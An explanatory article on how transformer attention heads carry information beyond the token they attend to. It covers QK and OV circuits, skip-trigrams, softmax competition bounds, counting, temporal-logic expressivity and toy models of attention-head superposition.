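# How attention heads in transformers carry information beyond the single token they attend to

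## What an attention head reads, weighs and writes

A transformer is a type of neural network, and nearly all current large language models are transformers. The model splits a text into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Most of a transformer's parts work on one place in the text at a time. Only attention heads move information from one place to another, so understanding how a model uses its context requires finding out what its heads move. Heads are usually described as copying information from the token they attend to, which is correct but incomplete, because a head can also carry information about tokens it hardly attended to, in two quite different ways.

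### One head at work on one sentence

If each word in the unfinished sentence "Keep that in" is a single token, the text has three positions, and the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a fixed vector learned during training. Each layer then adds its output to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the stream's width at hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. What a layer adds stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it, so the vector can come to hold much more than its token's identity.

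Attention layers, each a set of heads running in parallel, alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. When a head computes its output for the position of "in", where the model has to predict the next word, that position is the destination. The head can read only from the destination and earlier positions, which are its possible sources.

The head multiplies the destination's vector by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies each source's vector by another learned matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, is the attention score. Suppose the scores are 2 for "Keep", 0 for "that" and 1 for "in" itself. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives attention weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

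A third matrix, $W_V$, turns each source token's vector into a value vector, often only 64 or 128 numbers long. The head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and sums the results. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the sum back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the stream at "in". If training has gone well, this raises the logit of "mind".

In symbols, let $x_i$ be the destination's vector, $x_j$ a source's vector and $d_h$ the length of the head's queries and keys. The score, the weight and the head's output are

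$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The denominator of $a_{ij}$ sums over all the sources, so they compete for weight. If we replace "that" with a word whose score is 3, the weight on "Keep" drops from 0.67 to 0.24, although "Keep" still has a score of 2 and the same vector. This competition comes from softmax, not from attention in general. In linear attention, a variant that drops the softmax and needs less compute, each weight depends only on the query and that one source's key. *Softmax Linear Attention* (2026) attributes the variant's difficulty picking out a single best match to this lack of competition.

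Since the weights must sum to one, a head also cannot attend to nothing. Elhage and colleagues observed that when no source matches, heads sometimes attend to a default token with a small value vector. Attention can also spread over several tokens. A worked example in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) puts weights of 30.9, 44.0 and 25.1 per cent on "refund", "order" and "please", so the output is a blend of all three. The phrase "the attended token" refers to the case where one weight is close to 1.

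### Where to attend and what to write

In the formulas, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only as a product, and so do $W_O$ and $W_V$, so we can describe a head with two matrices instead of four. The QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, is a fixed linear map that determines what the head writes, given the vector at the attended position.

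The QK and OV circuits can be studied separately, as a thought experiment from Elhage and colleagues shows. They imagine running a model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with those weights fixed. In the second run, each head's output is a linear function of the source vectors, and the QK circuit no longer affects it. A researcher can therefore work out what a source vector would contribute at full weight without knowing why the head attended there, and can work out which pairs of vectors score highly without knowing what would move between them. The OV circuit has no access to the destination or to the other sources, so once the weight $a_{ij}$ is set, the contribution of source $j$ depends only on $x_j$.

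Real models also rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, and many use rotary position embeddings, which make the query and key maps vary with position. Attention scores in those models depend partly on positional information that is not in the residual stream, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

The two circuits are separate in the algebra, but they may still be related in a trained model, because training adjusts both at once, on the same texts. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary evidence that where information moves and what information moves are coupled.

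### The one-layer case and its skip-trigrams

The simplest transformer with attention has one attention layer and no MLP layers. No earlier layer has written anything, so the vector at a source position is just the embedding of its token (leaving aside how the model handles word order). Because the vocabulary is finite, we can describe the whole head in two tables. Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. Then $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ lists the score for every pair of destination and source tokens, and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ lists how much each source token, if attended to, raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

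Elhage and colleagues searched these tables for large entries and read them as skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely to come next". For example, an earlier "keep" and a current "in" make "mind" more likely. An earlier "Israel" and a current "K" make "nes" more likely, as the next part of "Knesset". Many of the rules repeat the source. If "Ralph" with a space in front is one token but "Ralph" without the space splits into "R" and "alph", a head can attend from "R" back to the whole name and promote "alph". In one model, 10 of the 12 heads were mainly copying, according to a summary statistic that the researchers trusted but did not consider conclusive.

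The tables also explain some odd mistakes. A head stores a rule about three tokens as the product of two rules about pairs, one for source and destination, the other for source and next token. To support both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", the entry for "keep" has to promote both "mind" and "bay". The head then also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the destination token ("in" or "at") can change how much of the "keep" vector arrives but not the vector itself.

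This leads easily to the common interpretation that each token has its own fixed vector, which the head adds at the destination when it attends to that token. Under this interpretation, the destination receives the identity of the attended token but no information about the rest of the text.

### Two things the common reading leaves out

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the attention weight depends on every source through the softmax. Buck Shlegeris (2023) proved in *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams* that this dependence lets even one-layer models compute things that no collection of skip-trigrams can.

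Suppose a head at the word "so" gives "not" a score of 8, "good" a score of 4 and every other token a score of 0. In "The film was good, so", "good" receives about 92 per cent of the attention. In "The film was not good, so", "not" receives about 98 per cent and "good" about 2 per cent. Strong attention to "good" is therefore a sign that "not" is absent. Information from selection is what one can infer about the rest of the text from the head attending to this token and not to others.

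The model can use the inference because a source token influences the training of the OV circuit in proportion to the attention weight it received. Sentences with "not" therefore barely affect what the head learns to write for "good", and the vector for "good" can come to mean something like "favourable verdict, nothing negates it". Without the competition for attention, the same vector would have to serve for both kinds of sentence and would be vaguer.

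Using a small trained model, Greenspan and Wynroe (2023) suggested in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* that heads can "implicitly copy information from multiple tokens" while attending to one. This does not establish how common the behavior is in large models. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) list the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" among the things they would like to see counted, but their own methods would miss it because they examine one pair of positions at a time.

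The other omission is stored context. In a model with more than one layer, the attended position may already hold information about other tokens, because earlier heads wrote it there. Kamath and colleagues traced a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a text that mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and breaks off after a second "Aunt". Early heads had attended from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt", in effect recording at the position of "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". Later heads at the second "Aunt" then attended to "Sally", in part because the vector there marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed that marking from the keys of these heads, the model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names.

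That experiment shows that stored context influences where a head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since the earlier head's output enters through the later head's keys. The later head computes its value vector from the same residual-stream vector, so stored context can also affect what it writes, which they call V-composition. Evidence for K-composition doesn't establish V-composition, because a head may use the stored information about "Aunt" to find "Sally" and then pass on only "Sally".

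### Same vector or different vector

It is easy to run information from selection and stored context together, since in both cases a head that attends to one token ends up conveying something about others. A line of algebra keeps them apart. Split the source's vector into the token's embedding $e_j$ and everything that earlier layers have added, $c_j$. Ignoring the rescaling, what the OV circuit produces is

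$$W_{OV}\,x_j = W_{OV}\,e_j + W_{OV}\,c_j .$$

The term with $e_j$ is the same every time the token occurs, and information from selection needs only this term. Through it, the head writes the same vector for "good" in every text, scaled by the attention weight, but training can tune that vector to the contexts in which the head attends to "good". Stored context is in the term with $c_j$, which makes the value vector itself change with the context. If an earlier head has marked "good" as preceded by "not", a later head could attend to "good" with the same weight in both sentences about the film and write two different vectors.

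A one-layer model can carry information from selection but not from stored context, because it has no earlier layer to store any. In deeper models, a single head may well use both.

*Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a value vector context-free if it is computed from the token's embedding alone, and context-dependent if it is computed from the full residual stream. The output of a head with context-free value vectors can still depend on context, because the head's queries and keys draw on the surrounding text. Which token receives the most attention, and by how much, can therefore still be informative.

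### Features, and how researchers get at them

Descriptions such as "name of an aunt or uncle" refer to features, which are properties of the text that the model represents. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the model's activations, the vectors it computes as it runs. Models seem to store far more features than their activations have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. The term also applies when a model has more attention behaviours than heads, with behaviours spread across several heads.

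Overlapping features are hard to read directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites activations as sums of a few of them. Anthropic's running collection of interpretability research, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, includes work on SAEs for a one-layer transformer from October 2023 and for Claude 3 Sonnet from May 2024. Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream to see what information was stored at the position of "Sally".

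Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the one from another input to see what changes. Elhage and colleagues used a closely related method to measure how much a two-layer model gained from V-composition. They froze the attention weights and fed saved head outputs back in over repeated runs. The model gained little from V-composition, though they suspected that larger models would gain more.

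Patching can also distinguish stored context from information carried by selection in a particular head. The researcher freezes the attention weights and replaces the head's value vector with one computed from another text that has the same token at the attended position. If the head's output changes, the value vector held stored context. If the head relies on selection alone, its output does not change, because both texts produce the same value vector.

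## Mathematical arguments: what choosing one token reveals about the others

Because sources compete for attention, we can work backwards from the weight on one token to limits on the scores of all the others.

### From a weight to a gap in scores

Suppose a head gives the token X a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. The weights sum to one, so every other position $j$ has a weight of at most $\varepsilon$. When we divide that position's weight by X's, the softmax denominator cancels:

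$$\frac{a_j}{a_X} = e^{\,s_j - s_X} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_X - s_j \ge \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the minimum gap is ln 99, or about 4.6. A head that puts 99 per cent of its attention on X therefore gives every other position a score at least 4.6 lower than X's. For 90 per cent the minimum gap is 2.2, and for 99.9 per cent it is 6.9.

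If we fix the destination and ignore word order in a one-layer model, each token in the vocabulary has a single score that is the same in every text. Before seeing any text, we can therefore list the tokens that score higher than a given token X or less than 4.6 below it, including X itself. If the head then gives one occurrence of X 99 per cent of its attention, no listed token appears at any other position the head can read, so X occurs only once among those positions.

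The weight on X doesn't have to be high to rule out other tokens. If X has weight $a$, no other score can exceed $s_X + \ln\frac{1-a}{a}$. In the film example, "not" scores 8 and "good" scores 4, so a weight of just 5 per cent on "good" limits every other score to about 6.9, which rules out "not".

The bound takes the other positions one at a time, but they have to share $\varepsilon$ between them, which gives a stronger condition:

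$$\sum_{j \ne X} e^{\,s_j - s_X} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If one other token scores 5 below X, X still gets over 99 per cent of the attention, but a second such token brings it below 99 per cent. If a text has 1,000 other positions with equal scores, each must score at least 11.5 below X for X to keep 99 per cent. It is therefore harder for a head to concentrate its attention on one token in a long text. A head whose scores never differ by more than 10 can give one token at most 98 per cent of the attention in a text of 512 tokens, and at most 18 per cent in a text of 100,000.

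### What each assumption contributes

The inequality holds for every softmax head in every layer. We need the assumptions only for the step from scores to absent tokens.

A token's score depends on the destination. "Not" might outscore "good" when the destination is "so" but score lower when it is "because". Someone who sees the weight but not the destination can therefore rule out only those tokens whose scores would be too close to the attended token's score for every destination. This matters little for the model, because the destination's vector already contains the destination's own token.

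Adding layers weakens the inference more. Stored context can affect a later head's keys, so "not" can have a different score each time it occurs. An earlier layer might have marked one "not" as belonging to another clause, and this could lower its score enough to let "good" take nearly all the attention. A weight of 99 per cent still shows that no other position holds a vector scoring within 4.6 of the one at "good", but it now excludes something like "a negation that applies to this verdict". That may be more useful to the model than excluding a word, but nobody can work it out from the table of token scores.

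Positional effects limit how far back the exclusion reaches. Suppose each step of distance lowers a score by 0.1, and some token would score 4 higher than X at the same distance. If that token is 86 positions farther back than X, its score is 4.6 below X's, and X can still receive 99 per cent of the attention with the token present. Strong attention to X then shows only that the token is missing from the more recent text.

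### Counting with a resting token

Intermediate weights can reveal how many matches there are. The clearest case is a head with a resting token, meaning a default token, such as a marker at the start of the text, that adds almost nothing to the output. Let the resting token have a score of 0 and let $n$ matching tokens each have a score of $s$, with all other scores too low to matter. Since $e^0 = 1$, the resting token's weight is

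$$a_{\text{rest}} = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{s}}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad n = e^{-s}\left(\frac{1}{a_{\text{rest}}} - 1\right).$$

With $s = 0$, one match leaves the resting token with half of the attention and three matches leave it with a quarter. The destination receives the rest, in the form of the matching tokens' shared value vector scaled by $1 - a_{\text{rest}}$. Its length therefore grows with the count, though how visibly depends on $s$:

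| Score of a match | Resting weight, n = 1 | Resting weight, n = 3 | Total weight on matches, n = 1 | Total weight on matches, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 99.3% | 98.0% | 0.67% | 1.98% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.22% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

At −5, the output almost triples as the number of matches goes from one to three, so the head comes close to counting them. At 5, the output hardly changes, so it in effect indicates only that there was a match.

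If we remove the resting token, $n$ equal matches get a weight of $1/n$ each, so their contributions add up to the same vector for any $n$. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves this for models with neither positional encodings nor a mask on later tokens. Attention in such models preserves only the proportions of the tokens, so the strings "10" and "1100" receive the same representation. Adding a start token makes their representations different. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) describes a head that spreads its attention evenly over the start token and the $i$ positions up to the current one, and outputs the number of matches divided by $i+1$. Two such fractions at the same position share a denominator, so a later layer can determine which count is larger.

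Trained models can learn a version of this. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, trained one-layer models to output how often each token occurs in a sequence. For the input A, B, D, D, B, B, the correct output is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The sequences had ten tokens from an alphabet of 32. One model with softmax, a start token and only two hidden neurons in its MLP reached 99.9 per cent accuracy, and its attention weight on the start token changed with the count. When the researchers varied the start token's share of the MLP's input by hand, the predicted count changed too.

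That model unexpectedly gave low weights to copies of the token it was counting and high weights to all the others, so in a sequence of fixed length, more copies made the softmax denominator smaller and left more attention for the start token. Softmax models without a start token came close to full accuracy only when the embedding dimension and the number of hidden neurons in the MLP both exceeded the number of tokens in the alphabet. Models with neither softmax nor a start token could count with a single hidden neuron, which suggests that normalisation causes the difficulty.

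Large counts are harder to recover from the resting token's weight because each extra match changes it less. With $s = 0$, going from one match to two lowers the weight from 0.50 to 0.33, while going from 99 to 100 lowers it only from 0.0100 to 0.0099. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) analyse a similar head that attends only to copies of the token it is counting, so the MLP receives the reciprocal of the count. They prove that an MLP with ReLU activation can recover the exact count only if its width grows in proportion to the length of the text.

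How much an attention weight can convey also depends on numerical precision. In *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, Kozachinskiy (2024) points out that with infinitely precise numbers, one softmax layer can encode the entire input in its output, and a large enough MLP can then compute anything from it. Kozachinskiy proves that even with infinite precision, a one-layer model cannot tell whether two numbers in a list add up to zero unless its embedding dimension or its MLP grows as a power of the list's length. Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number, so an attention weight conveys far less than an infinitely precise one could.

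### A task that skip-trigrams cannot solve

Shlegeris's counterexample uses a language with only four texts: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model sees three characters and has to predict the fourth. After A, the character C calls for T and D calls for F. After B, it is the other way round. One attention layer with two heads solves the task, using these scores from the destination Q:

| Source token | Head 1: score | Head 1: writes | Head 2: score | Head 2: writes |
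|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | – | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | – |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | – | −100,000 | – |

The input ACQ contains no B, and Head 1 gives A and Q enormous negative scores, so it puts all its weight on C and raises the logit of T. Head 2 puts all its weight on A and writes nothing. On BCQ, Head 1 puts all its weight on B and writes nothing, while Head 2 attends to C and raises the logit of F. The inputs with D work the same way, with T and F exchanged.

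Each head always writes the same thing for C. Head 1 can safely write T because it attends to C only when B is absent. Scores in the hundred thousands keep the example simple, but scores of 5, 0 and −5 would work almost as well. With those, C would get 98.7 per cent of Head 1's attention after A and 0.7 per cent after B.

To see that skip-trigrams cannot solve the task, let $f(A)$ be the total amount by which an earlier A, with Q as the current token, raises the logit of T relative to that of F. Define $f(B)$, $f(C)$ and $f(D)$ in the same way, and let $b$ be the contribution of Q alone. A sum of skip-trigrams gives the right answers only if

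$$f(A)+f(C)+b > 0, \qquad f(B)+f(D)+b > 0,$$
$$f(A)+f(D)+b < 0, \qquad f(B)+f(C)+b < 0.$$

Adding the inequalities in the top row shows that $f(A)+f(B)+f(C)+f(D)+2b$ is positive, but adding those in the bottom row shows that it is negative, so the inequalities cannot all hold. This is true for any number of rules or heads in the sum.

The task is an exclusive-or, because the answer is T if exactly one of "A came first" and "D came second" is true. Knowing any single earlier character leaves both answers equally likely. Shlegeris's proof sketch treats the skip-trigrams as inputs to a logistic regression, which cannot learn exclusive-or because no straight line separates the two classes.

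A rule that looks at two earlier tokens together would solve this particular task, but Shlegeris argues that longer rules don't repair the description in general. Softmax makes all the scores interact, and for any fixed rule length, one attention layer with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can solve tasks that sums of such rules cannot. One head is enough to go beyond skip-trigrams. The proof uses two because exclusive-or, which requires two heads, makes it short.

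### Competition, and whether weights are readable without data

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the framework paper by Elhage and colleagues, replied that he understands the example as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared it to proteins: one that binds strongly can block one that binds weakly, but it is still reasonable to describe proteins by their binding strengths. Similarly, he said, skip-trigrams remain a sound description of a head as long as one remembers that they compete. He admitted that he had known about the competition but hadn't realised it could produce behaviour like this. He added that the paper's phrase "independent skip-trigram models" meant that heads are independent of one another, not that the skip-trigrams within a head are.

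The two tables of a one-layer model determine its output on every text, but adding up the rules as if each acted alone does not give that output.

Shlegeris also made a broader claim, which Olah did not accept, that even if a particular one-layer model implements only skip-trigrams, nobody can read them off the weights without knowing what texts the model works on. He imagined a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but has no effect in Python code, because there it attends strongly to Python keywords and writes nothing. A researcher who went through its skip-trigrams one by one would find many rules about nouns and miss that none of them operates in a Python file. Shlegeris reported that participants in REMIX, an interpretability programme, had tested the skip-trigram description on a real one-layer model and found that it fitted "somewhat but not excellently".

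Olah agreed that researchers should look at models running on real texts, but he worried about explanations that depend on those texts. He wants to know whether models will be safe in situations unlike their training, where such explanations may fail. Similarly, you can predict what happens in an unusual mixture of proteins from a full table of binding strengths, but not from a list of which proteins usually block which others. Olah had seen a narrow explanation fail before. In Anthropic's early days, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and immediately found interesting patterns. When he returned to the full range of training texts, the components he thought he had understood were mostly doing other things.

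By the softmax bound, the weights alone determine which tokens strong attention to X rules out, and this holds on any text, however strange. How much information the exclusion gives depends on the texts. Suppose "not" occurs in one in ten of the sentences where a head might attend to "good". Learning that it is absent then gives about 0.15 bits. If "not" never occurred in such sentences, its absence would give no information, however high its score. The training texts also determine what the vector for "good" represents. So a researcher can use Olah's full table to predict what a head will do on an unfamiliar text, but interpreting the head's output on a familiar one requires Shlegeris's facts about the data.

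### The most recent match and the operator "since"

As the gaps between scores grow, softmax approaches hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on one position. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) shows what transformers built from such heads can compute. In the paper's model, a head attends to the highest-scoring position, and a fixed rule breaks ties by choosing either the most recent or the earliest. Under the masking most relevant to language models, a head can read only positions before its own. The basic model has no positional encodings.

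If a head breaks ties by attending to the most recent match, we can infer that nothing after that position matches, though any number of earlier positions may. This corresponds to "since", an operator in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The statement "P since Q" is true at a position if Q was true at some earlier position and P has been true at every position in between.

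Suppose a log records when someone switches a lamp on or off, among other entries. The lamp is lit if there has been an "on" and no "off" since. A head can check this by attending to the most recent "on" or "off" and reading which one it is. It attends to "on" after "off, on, wait, wait", so the lamp is lit, and to "off" after "on, wait, off, wait", so the lamp is dark. If the log contains neither word, the model uses a default answer. To evaluate "P since Q" in general, the head attends to the most recent position where P fails or Q holds, then reads whether Q holds there.

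The translation also works in reverse. Suppose a head looks for the most recent position with property S and reads from it whether V holds, with D as the default if nothing has property S. Yang and colleagues show that the head computes

$$\big(\neg S \ \textbf{since}\ (S \wedge V)\big)\ \vee\ \big(\neg(\text{S earlier}) \wedge D\big).$$

In words, either S has been false ever since a position where both S and V held, or S never held and the default is true. The head's computation includes the condition that S has been false since then, although the head copies nothing from the positions it skipped.

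The paper's main theorem is that these transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages. A language is a set of strings, and it is star-free if one can define it from single symbols using "or", "not" and concatenation, with no operator for unlimited repetition. The set of strings ab, abab, ababab and so on is star-free, because one can describe them as the strings that don't start with b, don't end with a and never have the same letter twice in a row. The set of even-length strings of a's is not star-free. Heads that attend to the most recent match are enough to recognise all star-free languages if the model gives its answer at the last position.

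Most of these languages need several layers, because a statement can have one "since" inside another. An earlier layer works out the inner statement and stores the result at every position. A later head uses these results to choose where to attend. A deep hard-attention model therefore combines stored context with the information given by which token a head selects. Yang and colleagues also prove that adding a layer always lets the model recognise more languages.

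### Why softmax heads have trouble with "most recent"

The theorem does not cover softmax attention, which divides attention equally among positions that match equally well. Without positional information, nothing singles out the latest match. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, studied softmax transformers with fixed numerical precision, no positional encodings and heads that read only earlier positions. They proved that such models can express exactly what temporal logic can express with the single operator "at some earlier position". The models cannot express "since" in general, or even recognise a string by its last symbol.

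Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Hard Attention*, traced the loss to tie-breaking. Under these assumptions, hard attention that always takes the earliest match has exactly the same power as softmax attention, while hard attention that takes the most recent match has more. A head that takes the most recent match can read the previous position by treating every position as a match. A head that takes the earliest match can't do this at every point in a string, whatever it counts as a match.

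Trained models behaved as the theory predicts. Li and Cotterell trained softmax transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. At least one training run reached 100 per cent accuracy on each of the five languages within the predicted limit, but no run did on any of the seven languages outside it. On the task about the last symbol, the best transformer got 64.8 per cent, while an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, got 100 per cent.

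Positional information can restore part of what is missing. Jerad and colleagues suggest that encodings which favour recent tokens, such as ALiBi, work well partly because they approximate a preference for the latest match. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) examines heads that can read only a short window of preceding tokens. Combining them with ordinary heads adds a "yesterday" operator to the logic, which lets the model check the previous position. The combination is still weaker than full "since", because it cannot recognise balanced brackets nested up to two deep, which is a star-free language. In the paper's experiments, neither the sinusoidal nor the rotary positional encoding made up for the lack of local heads.

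It is less clear how far this carries over to practical models. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tested a slightly different form of the lamp problem. The strings contain instructions to write, ignore or read a bit, and after each "read" the model must produce the bit from the most recent "write". A single head can perform the lookup, and a small transformer can represent the whole task. Yet the trained transformers, including one with 19 million parameters, kept making occasional errors on unusually sparse or dense strings. A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs. Forcing the attention to be sharper cut the transformers' error rate about tenfold but did not eliminate errors.

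Jerad and colleagues see their result as a possible explanation, since a softmax head without positional information cannot locate the latest "write". Liu and colleagues point to other causes. When weights are limited in size, attention becomes diluted as the text grows longer, as with the head whose scores never differ by more than 10. They also show that in a simplified one-layer model with positional encodings, even hard attention can select the wrong position unless the weights satisfy an exact condition.

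### What the proofs establish about trained models

Shlegeris's two heads and the "since" construction prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Shlegeris thought his example would probably be easy to learn, but reported no training run. The flip-flop results show that a model can learn an unreliable solution even when a simple, exact one is available. In the counting experiments, training did produce the start-token method, although Behrens and colleagues found that the learned weights did not exactly match their construction. Proofs of impossibility do constrain trained models, because training cannot find weights that don't exist. But they apply only to models that meet their assumptions, and most language models have positional encodings.

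The softmax bound holds for every softmax head, whether the head was trained or built by hand. It shows what one could infer from an attention weight, but the model may not use that information. Even if the vector that a head writes for "good" reflects the absence of "not", the information may be redundant, because another head may directly detect whether "not" is present.

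## Small models trained on tasks with known answers

To find out whether training leads heads to carry information by selection, researchers train very small transformers on artificial tasks with known answers. If the vocabulary has only a dozen tokens, they can print every attention score and every effect on the logits, and see how the model gets its answers.

### One source token, several answers

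In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan describe training one-layer transformers on random tokens, with certain skip-trigrams added so that they appeared more often than chance. The skip-trigrams all began with the same token. For example, if 0 appeared earlier, the next token might be 4 when the current token was 1, and 5 when it was 2.

The researchers call such rules OV-incoherent. A head that attends to 0 promotes both 4 and 5, whether the current token is 1 or 2. This is the same fault that produces "keep … in bay".

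A model could avoid the fault by giving each rule its own head, but these models had more rules than heads. After training, each rule was spread over at least two heads. This can help because there can be more pairs of heads than heads. Four heads, for example, form six pairs, so six rules can each have their own pair, and both heads in the pair attend to 0 and promote that rule's answer. Each head belongs to three pairs and therefore promotes three answers, but only the right answer is promoted by both of the heads attending to 0. The May note treats this as superposition of attention behaviours and advises caution about studying any head in isolation.

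However, they had not worked out the algorithm in their trained models. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah explained how a simpler model with two heads does the task, and two heads turned out to be enough for many of these rules.

Head 0 always attends to the current token and promotes the answer that would be right if 0 had appeared earlier. Head 1 attends to 0 if there is one, and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, Head 1 also attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of Head 0's output. So after "0 … 1" the model predicts 4, and after a 1 with no earlier 0 the two outputs cancel and every token is equally likely. If $v$ is what Head 0 writes and $w$ is Head 1's weight on the current token, the sum is

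$$v - w\,v = (1-w)\,v .$$

If 0 scores 5 higher than the current token, $w$ is 0.7 per cent and 99.3 per cent of the prediction survives.

Head 1 depends on information carried by which token it attends to. Its OV circuit reads only the token 1, but cancelling the prediction of 4 is correct only if 0 is absent. Head 1 attends to the 1 only when 0 is absent.

In trained models, each head takes on some of the skip-trigrams, so neither is simply the predicting head or the cancelling head. Conerly, Jermyn and Olah were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right name, at least if superposition means features stored as directions in activation space.

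### Two heads with opposite preferences

In Anthropic's task, the answer depends on one source and the destination. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Greenspan and Wynroe kept the destination fixed and made the answer depend on two sources, a case they call OV-coherent.

The vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 11. In the inputs that matter, the last token is 0, exactly two earlier tokens are signal tokens from 1 to 4, and the rest are noise from 5 to 11. The two signal tokens may be the same, and their order makes no difference, so there are ten possible pairs. Each pair has its own arbitrary answer. For 1 and 4 the answer is 3, for two 3s it is 7, and for 3 and 4 it is 8. The model has one attention layer, no MLP and two heads of dimension 5, and it learned to answer every input correctly.

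Each head learned to rank the signal tokens. Head 0 attends to a 2 if the input contains one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. Head 1 uses the reverse order: 1, 4, 3, 2. Each head puts nearly all its attention weight on one token at a time.

With all-or-nothing attention, the two heads must rank the signal tokens in opposite orders. If they ranked any two different tokens the same way, both would attend to the same one and miss the other. With identical orders, the model would always receive only one of the two tokens, and its best guess at the pair would be right in only 7 of 16 cases.

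Suppose the input is "3 … 4 0". There is no 2, so Head 0 attends to 3. It promotes the answers for 3 with 1, 3 with 3, and 3 with 4, but not for 3 with 2, because it would attend to the 2 if there were one. There is no 1, so Head 1 attends to 4. It promotes the answers for 4 with 2, 4 with 3, and 4 with 4, but not for 4 with 1. The only answer that both heads promote is the one for 3 and 4, so the model outputs 8.

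How much Head 0 can rule out depends on which token it attends to. If each signal token is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 4, the cases are:

| Head 0 attends to | Absent from the input | Pairs still possible | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 4 (2 with 1, 2, 3 or 4) | 7 in 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 (3 with 1, 3 or 4) | 5 in 16 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 (4 with 1 or 4) | 3 in 16 |
| 1 | 2, 3 and 4 | 1 (1 with 1) | 1 in 16 |

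Head 0 provides the most information when it attends to its lowest-ranked token, but this case is the rarest. Specifying the pair takes 3.25 bits on average, and the token that Head 0 attends to provides 1.75 of them. A head that attended to one of the two signal tokens at random would provide only 1.25 bits, since attending to a 3 would reveal nothing about the other token. The ranking therefore adds half a bit per input.

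The model does not need the exclusions when the two signal tokens are different. If each head promoted all four pairs containing its token, then for the tokens 3 and 4, for example, the correct pair would be the only one promoted twice. The exclusions matter when a token is repeated. On "3 … 3 0", both heads attend to 3, and without exclusions they would promote the same four answers equally. But Head 0's attention to 3 rules out a 2, and Head 1's attention to 3 rules out a 1 and a 4. This leaves only the pair of 3s, and the model outputs 7.

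### Whether the model needs the ranking, and whether this is superposition

Lawrence Chan, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment on the post that a single head can solve the task without any ranking. The head attends equally to both signal tokens, and its OV circuit stores a table with a row for each of the four signal tokens and a column for each of the ten answers. In each row, the answer for that token paired with itself gets a 3, the answers for its pairs with the other three tokens get a 2, and the remaining six answers get a 0.

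On "3 … 4 0", the head adds the rows for 3 and 4. The answer for 3 and 4 scores 2 + 2 = 4, the answers for two 3s and for two 4s score 3 each, and no other answer scores more than 2. On "3 … 3 0", the answer for two 3s scores 6 and the next-highest answers score 4. Equal attention halves these sums without changing their order. Scaling up the table makes the model as confident as needed.

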